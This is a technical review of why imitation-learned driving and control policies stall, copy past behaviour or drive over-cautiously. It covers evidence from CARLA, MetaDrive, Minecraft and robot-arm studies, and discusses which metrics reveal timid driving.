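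Researchers have tried several ways to get a stopped cloned driver to start again, such as making the network predict its speed from the image, hiding the history in some training examples, or giving changepoints extra weight.

### A 2025 benchmark with changed destinations

More recent planners can take similar shortcuts. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Li, Yu and colleagues in which a simple network that relied on the car's own state outperformed much more complex systems. The comparison was open-loop, so the simple network only had to predict how the recorded car would continue.

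Zhou and colleagues wanted a closed-loop test in which carrying on as before would fail. They took 3,888 scenes of real driving from the Waymo Open Dataset and kept the first second of each. They then searched along the lanes for other destinations at about the same distance, which the car could reach by turning, going straight on or changing lane. This gave about 9,100 test cases. Several cases can share a recorded past but require different driving, so a planner that only extends that past will miss many of the destinations.

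The test used one imitation planner, Motion Transformer (MTR), which predicts six possible paths for the next eight seconds. MTR completed 51% of runs on the original destinations. With the new destinations added, it completed 21%, and the share of runs labeled "stuck" rose from 33% to 61%. Collisions hardly changed, from 12% to 14%.

Most of that drop is weak evidence about copying because MTR could not know that the destination had changed. Its only inputs are the map and the vehicles' past movements, and it normally follows the path it considers most probable. Zhou and colleagues consider this comparison unfair, so they also ran a version that follows whichever of the six paths ends nearest the destination. That version completed 31% of runs and got stuck in 45%. This is better evidence that the planner has trouble departing from the usual course, though some of the new destinations may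 be harder to reach.

We can learn even less about stalls from the benchmark. A run counts as stuck if the car does not arrive, collide or leave the road, so a car that drives smoothly past the right exit counts as stuck. Zhou and colleagues also removed the scenes where the recorded car stood still, which a test of restarting would need.

### Doing nothing in Minecraft

Cloned game players can also get stuck in a pause. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) trained a clone on recordings of people playing Minecraft. The most common human action, at 35% of the total, was to press no key and leave the mouse still. People did this while waiting for something in the game to finish, for example, or when they left to get a glass of water. In many cases, the clone did nothing for more than 95% of its actions.

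Under the two-state model, if the clone began pauses as often as people did, its chance of ending one in any given frame must have been about 35 times lower than theirs to raise the idle share from 35% to 95% (own arithmetic).

Removing idle frames from the training data led the clone to craft more items of every kind measured, which supports the idea that the pauses in the recordings caused the problem. Removing only pauses of three or more frames worked slightly better than removing every idle frame, although each result came from a single training run.

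Idleness in the same project also had a cause unrelated to copying. One version of the clone decided separately whether to press each key, and it often did nothing even though its training data contained no idle frames. In the project's example, people either move forward and attack, or move left and drop an item, with equal probability. A clone that presses each of the four keys independently half the time will press none of them in one frame out of 16 (own arithmetic), which no human player did.

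An agent can also be stuck while it is still trying to move. *Improving Behavioural Cloning with Human-Driven Dynamic Dataset Augmentation* (Malato, Jehkonen and Hautamäki, 2022) reports that a cloned Minecraft player got stuck for very long periods in 14 of 20 three-minute games. It had run into walls or blocks and failed to get around them. In a log of positions, this player would look like one that does nothing, so diagnosing inertia also requires checking the actions, as the eight-second rule does.

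### Pauses on robot arms

Recordings of people guiding robot arms contain pauses too. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced a widely used method for cloning robot skills, defines idle actions as commands that repeat the same position or have almost no velocity. Policies that predict one action at a time easily overfit to these pauses. In real-world experiments, two earlier methods, BC-RNN and IBC, often got stuck unless the researchers removed the idle actions from the training data. Diffusion Policy is less sensitive to pauses because it predicts a whole sequence of actions.

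An invented example shows why predicting a sequence of actions helps. Suppose a person holds the arm still for 19 rows and moves it in the 20th, and all 20 camera images look the same. For a policy that predicts one action from one image, "stay" is right in 19 cases out of 20. If the policy predicts the next 15 actions instead, the sequence includes the movement for 15 of the 20 images (own arithmetic). A policy that carries out such a sequence without checking the camera again will usually get past the pause.

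At a traffic light, the clone fails to use the signal to go, even though it is in the image. In the arm example, the image contains no signal to move, because the person's decision depended on something they remembered, such as how long they had already waited. In *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call such a demonstrator non-Markovian, because their next action depends on the past as well as on what is visible now. They argue that this is the main reason robot policies do better when they carry out long sequences of actions without using new images, since most of these policies receive only the latest one or two images.

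They tested the idea by training the same kind of policy on two sorts of demonstrators, one whose actions depended on the past and one whose actions depended only on the current state. Each policy took two images as input and predicted 15 actions, and they varied how many of those it carried out before predicting again. Across four simulated tasks, policies trained on demonstrators without memory generally did best when they made a new prediction after every action. The advantage of carrying out long sequences largely depended on the demonstrator's use of memory. Pausing is only one way a demonstrator can use memory, so the result is only indirect evidence about stalls.

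Zhang and colleagues, whose work Zeng and colleagues discuss, found instead that long sequences helped on a tool-hanging task even when the demonstrator had no memory. They attribute this to long sequences limiting the build-up of small errors. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the earlier study used too little training data. They also point out that its demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time. Keeping only the successful demonstrations could have made the actions depend on the past, even though the demonstrator had no memory.

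When Zeng and colleagues gave their policies a long enough history, carrying out long action sequences no longer helped, and the policies that took a new observation after every action performed best. They name causal confusion as the reason most robot policies use so little history. History can help their robot arm even though it encourages copying in a cloned driver, because the two need different information. The arm's policy needs a history to determine how long the arm has been still, while the car's policy can detect a green light from the current image. A longer history would also give the car's policy more evidence of what the car was doing a moment ago.

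## How can a policy become slower than its teacher?

A cloned driver that restarts after every stop can still take longer than its demonstrator. Training may have averaged fast and slow driving into a speed in between, or the clone may have copied a slow demonstrator. If a person took the wheel only in emergencies, the recording contains too much braking. The demonstrator may also have slowed for hazards that the clone cannot see. Researchers have measured how a slow demonstrator affects driving time, but the evidence for the other causes is mostly collision counts and informal observations of the car's behaviour.

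### A speed that nobody drove

Suppose that 60% of demonstrators cross a junction at 8 m/s and 40% stop, and that nothing in the observation shows which of the two a demonstrator is about to do. The clone has to output one speed v for all of them. With squared error, its average loss is

0.6(v − 8)² + 0.4v²,

which is smallest at 4.8 m/s, the mean of the recorded speeds. With absolute error, the average loss is

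0.6|v − 8| + 0.4|v|,

which falls from 4.8 at a standstill to 3.2 at 8 m/s, so the clone crosses at full speed like the majority. If the share of demonstrators who stop rises to 51%, the minimum jumps to zero and the clone always stops (own arithmetic).

At 4.8 m/s the clone is no slower than the average demonstrator, but it is over-cautious where crossing was safe and drives at the cyclist where the demonstrators stopped for one. Training with absolute error avoids this in-between speed, but a small change in the data can then switch the clone from crossing to stopping.

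A network can instead treat speeds as classes and output a probability for each, here 60% for 8 m/s and 40% for zero. The policy must then turn these probabilities into a single speed. Choosing the most likely class gives 8 m/s, the same speed as minimizing absolute error. Averaging the speeds, weighted by their probabilities, gives 4.8 m/s, the same speed as minimizing squared error. The policy can also sample from the probabilities, which reproduces the demonstrators' mix of crossing and stopping if it samples once per junction and keeps to the result. If it samples again ten times a second, it alternates between throttle and brake, and the car rolls through at roughly the average speed.

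### What averaging did in CARLA

Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger argue in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) that many successful cloned drivers owe some of their safety to averaging. Their demonstrator was a program with four target speeds: 29 km/h for normal driving, 18 km/h in junctions, 7 km/h near pedestrians, and zero. The clone predicted waypoints, the positions the car should reach at fixed time intervals, and the spacing between them set its speed, which could fall anywhere from 0 to 29 km/h. It slowed at a green light that might have turned red and near a cyclist who might have cut in. When the cyclist did cut in, the lower speed let the car stop in time.

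The spread of speeds is weak evidence of averaging by itself. A car passes through every speed between 0 and 29 km/h when it accelerates, so the recorded positions contain in-between speeds even though the program's targets do not. Networks of this kind also usually learn waypoints with absolute error, which in the junction example would pick one of the two speeds. (Absolute error can still give an in-between answer if demonstrators start braking at different moments, because their later positions then vary continuously.)

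A second experiment provides better evidence. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the waypoints with a path for steering and a classifier for the target speed. They turned the classifier's probabilities into a speed either by taking the most likely class or by averaging. Each version drove 16 routes in two towns absent from the training data, and the figures average three training runs.

| How the clone chose its speed | Collisions with vehicles per km | Route completion |
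|---|---|---|
| Most likely class | 1.25 | 88% ± 2 |
| Probability-weighted average | 0.83 | 88% ± 1 |
| Waypoints | 0.70 | 90% ± 4 |

Averaging cut collisions by a third and left route completion unchanged. If the classifier gives 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to zero, the averaged target is about 17 km/h (own arithmetic), which leaves more time for the light to change or the cyclist to commit to a move. The comparison includes no travel times, so the size of the delay is unknown. The delay would lower route completion only if a car became so slow that its run ended early. These results therefore support the claim that averaging slows the car, but not that it keeps the car from finishing.

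Averaging might even help a stopped car start moving. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to 0 km/h and 10% to 29 km/h, choosing the most likely class keeps the car stopped. The average is 2.9 km/h (own arithmetic), so a controller that followed it exactly would creep forward.

Later results are more mixed. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) compared similar outputs in a planner that receives a list of nearby objects instead of camera images, and tested it on CARLA's newer, faster scenarios. With its best network design, waypoints alone now did worst, with a vehicle-collision rate of 0.95, compared with 0.59 for a path with a speed classifier and 0.40 for a path with waypoints used only for speed. Timeouts in individual scenarios also fell, from 0.16 to 0.05 and 0.04 respectively, so the safer versions were not getting stuck more often.

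Much of the first improvement probably comes from steering. When a car stands still, its waypoints all fall on one spot and don't show where to steer, whereas a path still does. It is less clear whether a classifier or waypoints should set the speed. With the path held fixed, switching from the classifier to waypoints raised the overall driving score from 10 to 24 in one network design but lowered it from 22 to 20 in another.

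The weights in the loss function also matter. Many classifiers count rare classes more heavily in training so that common ones do not dominate. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) tested this practice with a weight of 0.29 for a target speed of zero and 4.43 for 50 km/h. Suppose the demonstrator stood still in 90% of the rows that look like the current one and drove at 50 km/h in the rest. The weighted loss is smallest when the network gives each class a probability proportional to its weight times its frequency. These products are 0.26 for standing and 0.44 for driving, so the network gives driving a 63% probability (own arithmetic).

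Removing the weights therefore makes a clone more likely to stop. In Zimmerlin and colleagues' test on 400 short routes, removing them raised the driving score from 82 to 85 and route completion from 98% to 99%. They think the weights had led the clone to skip brief but important stops, because the zero-speed class contains both long waits at red lights and emergency braking for pedestrians. Stopping more readily did not reduce this driver's progress, but each route had only one scenario and so gave it few chances to get stuck.

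Averaging can also smooth out a driver's behaviour without slowing it. Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, trained a network on a person's highway driving with a squared-error loss and extra terms for staying in lane and keeping clear of the car ahead. In a simulated replay of one stretch, the network reproduced the person's main behaviour but not its quick variations, which the researchers call an averaging effect and attribute to the loss function. Their result doesn't show a lower average speed.

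### Copying a slow driver

The clearest measurements are of how the demonstrator's style affects the policy. Huang, Wu and Lv (2021), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Imitative Expert Priors for Autonomous Driving*, asked a person to make the same simulated left turn, across a busy four-lane road with no traffic light, in two styles. In the aggressive style, the person nudged into the junction until other cars yielded. In the conservative style, the person always stopped and waited for a large enough gap. The researchers recorded 40 successful turns in each style, trained separate clones on the two sets, and tested each clone in 50 new traffic situations.

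| Style of the demonstrations | Clone's success rate | Duration of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 72% | 14.89 ± 1.54 s |
| Conservative | 70% | 19.97 ± 2.12 s |

The conservative clone took about a third longer than the aggressive one, but their success counts differed by only one run out of 50 (own arithmetic). Copying a slower driver clearly produced a slower clone here, but not one that failed more often, partly because the time limit was 40 seconds. If the durations follow a bell curve, a limit of 18 seconds would have turned most of the conservative clone's successes into failures, but almost none of the aggressive clone's (own arithmetic).

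Huang and colleagues note that other vehicles in the simulation tended to yield to the learner's car even when it drove unsafely, which probably made the aggressive style look better than it was. The success rates also count both collisions and timeouts as failures, so the two clones may have failed in different ways.

By the definition used so far, the conservative clone is not over-cautious if it waits only as long as its demonstrator did. But waiting may be harder to learn than nudging. Huang and colleagues also used their clones to guide reinforcement learners. With ten demonstrations, the guided learner succeeded in 92% of aggressive turns and 70% of conservative ones. Both reached 96% only with all 40 demonstrations. They suggest that stopping for a gap is a subtle skill and that the moment to start crossing is ambiguous. A person who waits may accept a gap one time and let a similar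 one pass the next, and averaging matters when demonstrations differ in this way.

Nobody in this study mixed the two styles in one training set. A mixed set would test the junction example directly, because the same view would be paired with a nudge in some recordings and a stop in others. If averaging causes slowness, a clone trained on it with squared error should enter the junction more slowly than the aggressive clone, even in traffic where the aggressive person would have entered without waiting.

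### Learning from rescues

A recording of someone's driving can contain too much braking even if that person normally drives at a good pace. In Li, Peng and Zhou's Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), the learner drives, and a person with a steering wheel takes over when the situation looks dangerous. Training then favours the person's actions over the learner's and discourages actions that lead to takeovers. The trained policy was more conservative than policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. It tended to drive slowly and often gave way at junctions.

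The researchers' explanation is that people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. Suppose the learner passes through 100 junctions and the person takes over at ten of them, braking at eight. Braking makes up 80% of the person's recorded decisions at junctions, although the person saw a need for it at only 8% of the junctions (own arithmetic). A learner trained on the takeovers alone would brake far too often.

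HACO also learns from the stretches where the person did not intervene, so the distortion should be weaker than in the example. The explanation is plausible, but Li, Peng and Zhou did not test it. One test would be to have supervisors take over for needless slowness as readily as for danger, then see whether the trained policy drives faster.

The slow style had little visible effect on the main results. HACO's driver reached its destination in 83% of runs with 0.79 violations per run, compared with 82% and 0.73 for the best ordinary reinforcement learner tested. HACO's driver was therefore no less likely to arrive, but it wasn't measurably safer either.

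The car that never left its starting point, mentioned earlier, was a variant of HACO with a different penalty for takeovers. The normal version charges the learner a cost at the start of each takeover, calculated as

C = 1 − (a · h) / (|a| |h|),

where a is the learner's action and h is the person's, each made up of a steering value and a throttle or brake value. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite, as when the learner accelerates and the person brakes. The variant always charged 1.

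A fixed penalty causes trouble because people react late. Suppose the learner steers towards a cone and starts to correct itself just as the person takes over. The fixed penalty falls on the correction, while the normal penalty would be small because the person is steering the same way. Li, Peng and Zhou conclude that the learner could not learn to drive correctly. Standing still would have been an easy way to avoid the penalty, since it gives the supervisor less reason to intervene.

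Without the penalty, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road because it had learned to rely on takeovers. The penalty's design therefore affected whether the learner drove recklessly or stood still, although each variant was trained only once. This evidence is about reinforcement learning with a human supervisor, since ordinary cloning has no such penalty.

Even the normal cost may not penalise slowness. It compares only the directions of the two actions, so it is zero when the policy presses the throttle lightly and the person would press it fully. Other parts of HACO's training could still favour the person's pace.

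### Braking for something the clone cannot see

As in the earlier example of the parked lorry, a demonstrator program often knows about road users that the clone's camera cannot see. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state the resulting problem for any pair of situations s₁ and s₂ in which

f_S(s₁) = f_S(s₂), but π_T(f_T(s₁)) ≠ π_T(f_T(s₂)).

Here f_S gives the clone's observation of a situation, f_T gives the demonstrator's, and π_T is the demonstrator's policy. The two situations look identical to the clone, but the demonstrator acts differently in them. Since the clone has to respond to both in the same way, no amount of data can bring its copying error to zero.

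According to *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), the clone instead learns the demonstrator's behaviour averaged over whatever the clone cannot see. The paper's example is a corridor with a goal at one end. The demonstrator can see the goal and walks straight to it. The clone sees only nearby squares, and since the demonstrator went left as often as right, the clone picks a direction at random at each step until an end comes into view. If an end comes into view after eight steps in either direction, the clone needs 64 steps on average to see one (own arithmetic).

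Suppose a driver is passing parked vans, and a pedestrian is about to step out from behind one in five of them. The demonstrator slows from 8 to 2 m/s at those vans and passes the others at full speed, but the clone sees only the vans. If trained with squared error, the clone learns to pass every van at 6.8 m/s. With absolute error, it passes every van at 8 m/s, including those with a pedestrian. If most of the vans hid pedestrians, a clone trained with absolute error would pass them all at 2 m/s (own arithmetic). Hidden information can make a clone slow or dangerous, depending on the loss function and how often the hazard occurs.

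In the best experimental example from driving, the imitation policy became more dangerous than its teacher, not slower. Zimmerlin and colleagues' demonstrator slowed early for pedestrians who were about to enter the road, even when a parked vehicle still hid them. This looked more cautious than braking late but was harder to copy. The team adjusted the demonstrator to brake later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then easier to see. Clones of the adjusted demonstrator hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as clones of the original, while the demonstrator's own collision rate did not change.

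Evidence that hidden information causes needless slowness is less direct. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* describes a robot that cannot see the obstacle its teacher walked around, so it learns to make the same detour when there is no obstacle. Similarly, if a teacher brakes for a pedestrian the clone cannot see, the clone could learn to slow wherever the street looks the same.

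A clone may also fail to learn how to get the missing information. At the parked lorry, the clone should edge forward for a better view, but the demonstrator never needs to, so the recording contains no examples. *IGDrivSim* (2024), a driving benchmark for this mismatch, demonstrates the effect in a maze. A clone with a limited view never learned to explore when its demonstrator had a full view. When both had the same view, whether full or limited, the clone quickly learned the best policy, so the limited view alone did not cause the failure. The maze experiment does not test whether the missing skill leaves cars waiting at junctions.

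Future events can be hidden information too. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner learns to predict where the demonstrator's car will be over the next two seconds. If a parked car pulls out one second from now, the recorded positions already include the demonstrator's braking, although the parked car hasn't moved yet. The planner learned to slow in advance, apparently because the arrangement of parked cars in this CARLA scenario is recognisable. The researchers warn that such cues can cause random braking. They tested this in a single recorded scene by moving the planner's car closer to the parked one. The predicted speed fell at first, but when the cars were less than six metres apart, the planner predicted normal driving at 36 km/h and would have hit the parked car as it pulled out.

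One remedy is to restrict the demonstrator to what the clone can observe. Mammadov and colleagues train the demonstrator on a representation that keeps only the information both it and the clone can obtain. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) rewrote the rules of a CARLA demonstrator by hand so that it ignores road users outside the clone's camera view, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their lane.

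The researchers trained the same network on equal amounts of data from the old and new demonstrators. On 36 routes of about two kilometres, the clone's driving score rose from 22.5 ± 4.4 to 34.1 ± 1.5. On 220 routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. The score multiplies route completion by a penalty for violations, so the gain could have come from fewer collisions, more progress or both. Nor can the gain be credited to visibility alone, because they changed what the demonstrator could see and how carefully it drove at the same time.

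On the two-kilometre routes, the new demonstrator's route completion was 93%, compared with 100% for the old one, yet both scored 73. The new one must therefore have had milder penalties on average (own arithmetic). Its added caution may have kept it from finishing, although a route can also end early for other reasons. Nguyen and colleagues did not time the clones, so the clones' better scores do not show whether they became faster or slower.

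## Which measurements reveal over-caution?

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, counts 95 different measures, but success rate, collision rate and reward are the most common. None of these three can identify an over-cautious driver by itself. A low success rate can come from crashing, a low collision rate can come from standing still, and the reward hardly fell when Peng and colleagues' clone failed to arrive. Measures of speed, time and how runs end are more useful, though each misses something.

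### Three drivers with the same average speed

Suppose a route is one kilometre long, with a time limit of 400 seconds. The demonstrator drives at 30 km/h and waits 20 seconds for other traffic, so it arrives after 140 seconds. Three clones drive the route ten times each. The first moves at half the demonstrator's speed. The second moves as fast as the demonstrator but waits an extra two minutes at clear junctions. The third drives exactly like the demonstrator in seven runs, but in the other three it stops at a clear junction halfway along and never restarts. The table gives the results, which were calculated for this report.

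| Driver | Average speed | Speed while moving | Route completion | Average time of successful runs | Runs timed out | Needless waiting per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 25.7 km/h | 30 km/h | 100% | 140 s | 0% | 0 s |
| Slow throughout | 13.8 km/h | 15 km/h | 100% | 260 s | 0% | 0 s |
| Hesitates at junctions | 13.8 km/h | 30 km/h | 100% | 260 s | 0% | 120 s |
| Sometimes stalls | 14.0 km/h | 30 km/h | 85% | 140 s | 30% | 99 s |

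Average speed shows that all three clones are slower than the demonstrator, but not why. Average speed while moving distinguishes the first clone from the other two.

The average time of successful runs leaves out stalled runs, because they have no finishing time. Counting the three stalled runs as 400 seconds, the time limit, raises the third clone's average to 218 seconds, but this is still too low because the car would have stayed stalled past the limit. Reporting the share of runs finished by several times is more informative. The third clone has finished 70% of its runs after 150 seconds and is still at 70% after 300 seconds, while the other two go from none to all.

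Route completion doesn't account for time, so a driver can take twice as long as it should and still score 100%. The share of runs that time out does depend on time, but it also depends on the limit the researchers set. With a limit of 250 seconds instead of 400, the first two clones would fail every run.

Speed can also mislead in heavy traffic, where a car is slow for good reason. Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with 220 short routes, therefore measures the car's speed as a percentage of the surrounding traffic's speed. It does this at 20 checkpoints along each route and averages the results (*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). A value above 100 means the car is faster than the traffic (*Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving*, 2026).

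This measure detects a driver that is slow throughout better than one that stalls. A car that stops for good between two checkpoints never reaches the next one, so the stall may barely affect the average. A stalled car can also hold up the vehicles behind it, which lowers the speed it is compared with.

### How the run ended and what the car was doing

Logging why each run ended can separate stalling from slow driving. CARLA stops a run when the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or is "blocked", as *SimLingo* (2025) puts it, for more than 180 simulated seconds. A blocked car has stalled or is waiting behind something, while a car that runs out of time without being blocked was probably slow or hesitant.

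When runs can also end in a crash, stalls per junction reached is a better measure than stalls per run, because a car that has crashed can no longer stall. Suppose one clone reaches 100 junctions and stalls at ten of them. In the same number of runs, another crashes so often that it reaches only 40 junctions, and it stalls at six. The second clone has fewer stalls per run, but it stalls at 15% of the junctions it reaches, compared with 10% for the first.

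A throttle histogram shows how often the car applied each throttle value. Codevilla and colleagues drew one for the two policies that differed only in their random seed, and the policy that crashed more was also more likely to press the throttle hard. A histogram can distinguish a clone that applies no throttle from one that applies throttle but is stuck against a wall. It doesn't show where the car was, so a large bar at zero throttle could come from red lights, coasting, or needless stops.

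The most direct measure of over-caution is the time a car spends waiting at clear junctions. NoCrash, the CARLA leaderboard and Bench2Drive do not report it. Codevilla and colleagues came close, but they inferred their second policy's needless stops from its timeouts and throttle values rather than timing the waits. Timing them requires a rule for deciding when a junction is clear.

### Why a car that stops early looks safe

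A car can only hit things it gets near, so its violation count depends on its exposure, which is the distance or time over which violations could have occurred. Dividing the count by exposure gives a violation rate.

Suppose a one-kilometre route has ten evenly spaced obstacles. One driver hits a tenth of the obstacles it meets and always finishes, so it averages one violation per run. Another hits a quarter of them but always stalls after 200 metres, so it meets only two and averages half a violation per run. Counting violations per run makes the second driver look twice as safe, even though it has 2.5 violations per kilometre to the first driver's one (own arithmetic).

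Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reported the average distance between collisions for this reason. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated cars to drive on a motorway or to join one from a slip road, and tested each in 100 runs. The motorway car collided in 2% of its runs and the joining car in 1%. But the motorway car covered 98 km per collision and the joining car only 29 km, because the joining car's runs were much shorter.

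A rate per kilometre corrects for distance but not for difficulty. Joining a motorway is harder than driving along one, so a better rate doesn't make the motorway car the better driver. If a clone always stalls before roundabouts, its rate doesn't measure how it would handle one.

One remedy is to compare two drivers only over the part of the route that both reached. Another is to count how many pedestrians, junctions and obstacles each driver met, and report a separate violation rate for each type. Neither is perfect, because a clone that stalls only at busy junctions will mostly get across when traffic is light, so even its later kilometres are easier than average.

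### Was the MetaDrive clone really safer?

In Peng and colleagues' main experiment, the clone had less than a quarter as many violations per run as their own method, EGPO. The returns without the arrival bonus, about 351 points for the clone and 371 for EGPO, give an estimate of how far each one drove. If one point is one metre, the violation rates by distance are as follows (own arithmetic).

| | Clone | EGPO | EGPO divided by clone |
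|---|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 0.13 | 0.56 | 4.3 |
| Progress per run | 351 m | 371 m | 1.06 |
| Violations per kilometre | 0.37 | 1.51 | 4.1 |
| Average speed | 15.05 km/h | 27.52 km/h | 1.8 |
| Violations per minute | 0.09 | 0.69 | 7.4 |

Peng and colleagues describe the progress reward as forward movement but don't give its unit. The ratios in the last column don't depend on the unit.

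The clone covered almost as much road as EGPO, so correcting for distance barely changes the comparison. Most of the clone's low violation count therefore reflects safer driving. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its slow, conservative style. That is plausible, but the two drivers were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

The clone might still have avoided the worst hazards by stopping in front of them. On average it covered about 20 metres less per run than EGPO. Those 20 metres could explain the whole gap of 0.43 violations only if violations there were about 14 times as frequent per metre as EGPO's average (own arithmetic). That is unlikely if the clone stopped at random places, but more plausible if it tended to stop just before obstacles.

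The per-minute figure makes the clone look even better, partly because a stationary car adds minutes without any risk of driving into something. (If the published speeds are averages of each run's speed, the clone spent longer on the road than the table assumes, and the ratio is above 7.4.) The rate per kilometre is fairer for comparing drivers that are meant to reach a destination.

A score with a time-based denominator can reward a car for standing still, as Bench2Drive's comfort score does. It divides each run into one-second segments and counts a segment as comfortable if the car's acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits, which a parked car always does. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that this score had a correlation of 0.97 with time spent stationary across eight driving models. The correlation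 fell to 0.06 when they scored comfort per metre and fixed several coding errors.

If a car drives for 60 seconds, half of them comfortable, and then stalls for 180 seconds until CARLA ends the run, its comfort score rises from 50% to 87.5% because the stalled seconds count as comfortable (own arithmetic). Stalling also lowers the number of violations per minute.

### One mistake, several violations

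A violation count also depends on what counts as a separate event. *TransFuser* (Chitta, Prakash and colleagues, 2022) trained a cloned driver for CARLA and reported violations per kilometre, dividing the total for each type by the total distance driven. On a few routes, the car failed to change lanes on a busy multi-lane road and hit one vehicle after another, which added more than 20 collisions to its total. A person would probably describe each series as one failed lane change.

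Codevilla and colleagues raise a similar problem with the original CARLA benchmark, where a car that leaves the road and then crashes could be counted as committing one infraction or two. This matters for comparisons with a timid driver, because a car's first mistake can lead to more violations only if the car keeps moving.

NoCrash avoids the problem by ending the run at the first serious collision, but the car then never drives the rest of the route, so it is tested on less driving. Another option is to let the run continue, count all violations within, say, ten seconds of each other as one incident, and report both incidents and violations.

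### How many clean runs are enough?

A timid driver may finish a test without a single violation, which does not mean that its true rate is zero. If the chance of a violation in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the true violation rate could still be about 3% after 100 clean runs. Each NoCrash task has 25 runs, so a perfect result is compatible with a collision in about one run in nine. Showing that a driver commits a violation in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs (own arithmetic).

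Stalling makes the violation rate more uncertain because the driver covers less distance. If a driver completes 100 one-kilometre routes without a violation, its rate is probably below 0.03 per kilometre. A driver that also has no violations but stalls a fifth of the way along each route has driven only 20 km, so its rate is probably below 0.15 (own arithmetic).

A small number of violations is also weak evidence that one policy is safer than another. Wolf and colleagues also trained one car for both of their tasks, and it collided in 4% of its joining runs, compared with 1% for the car trained only to join. With 100 runs each, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 1% to 10% and 0.03% to 5% (calculated for this report), so the specialist may not be safer.

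The MetaDrive clone's figure of 0.13 may reflect very few violations. Peng and colleagues list five test runs per evaluation for EGPO. If they tested each of the five clones the same way, 0.13 means about three violations in 25 runs, and the true average could be between about 0.02 and 0.35. On the same assumption, EGPO's range is about 0.3 to 0.9 (own arithmetic). The clone was probably safer, but the ratio of 4 is only a rough estimate.

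### Telling caution from incompetence

A clone that fails to arrive may be over-cautious or unable to drive the route. Three steps help distinguish these two causes.

First, the demonstrator should drive the same scenes, with the same traffic and the same rules for ending a run. TransFuser shows why. Over 36 routes averaging 1.5 km, its results looked like this:

| Driver | Route completion | Blocked, per km | Timed out, per km | Collisions with vehicles, per km |
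|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 93% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 2.45 |
| Its demonstrator | 89% | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The demonstrator got blocked and ran out of time at least as often as the clone, so the clone's blocked runs and timeouts don't by themselves show over-caution. The clone's main fault was hitting other vehicles. Over three rounds of testing, the clone was blocked about 15 times and the demonstrator about 19 (own arithmetic), too few events to show a difference. The clone also had help from a rule that makes it creep forward after 55 seconds at a standstill.

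A very simple driver is a useful second comparison. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues built one that ignores its sensors, holds 5 m/s and steers towards the next point on the route. It succeeded on two of ten Bench2Drive routes, while two cloned drivers, UniAD and VAD, succeeded on three each. They also found that Bench2Drive's default controller often replaced the steering of the model under test. When they switched off this override, UniAD succeeded on none of the ten routes, so some of its apparent competence had come from the test software.

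The second step is to split the clone's waiting time into necessary and needless waits. In a simulator, this is possible because the program can save the state of the whole scene. For every moment t at which the clone is standing still, the tester restores the saved scene, lets the demonstrator take over and observes what happens. The needless waiting time is then

W = Δt · Σₜ Sₜ · Gₜ · Cₜ,

where Δt is the time between saved moments. Sₜ is 1 if the clone is standing still, Gₜ is 1 if the demonstrator moves off, and Cₜ is 1 if it gets through without a violation. Otherwise they are 0. The last two terms match the two halves of the definition of over-caution.

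Restoring every scene is slow, but forecasting collisions can replace some of that work. TransFuser's demonstrator already does this at junctions. It predicts how all vehicles will move over the next four seconds, assuming that its own car does not brake, and stops if it predicts a collision or would run a red light. A tester could run the same checks while the clone is waiting and count the seconds with no red light and no predicted collision. The forecast assumes that other drivers will keep doing what they are doing now, so the tester will sometimes count a junction as clear when a car is about to turn.

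Some waits need a third label because they are needless given the full simulator state but reasonable given the clone's observations. The clone's wait in the earlier example of the parked lorry is one of these, and adding it to W would make the clone look more over-cautious than it is.

The same set-up can also help diagnose stalls. After a needless stop, the demonstrator drives for a few seconds and then hands control back to the clone. If the clone then completes the route, its problem was probably a failure to restart. If it soon crashes or leaves the road, it lacked driving skill, which the stall had kept from showing.

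The third step is to repeat everything with several random seeds and keep each seed's results separate. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times and report that success rates in traffic could change by up to 42%. Results also vary between tests of the same trained network. When Chitta and colleagues tested one three times on the same routes, its driving score, a combined measure out of 100, ranged from 44 to 59. Averaging over seeds is fine for estimating how well a method works, but showing that a method produces timid drivers requires counting how many of the trained drivers are timid.

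### Is a stopped car safe?

A stopped car looks almost harmless when only collisions are counted, although other vehicles can hit it, as probably happened to the car that never left its starting point in MetaDrive. On a real road, a stopped car can also cause harm without being in a collision.

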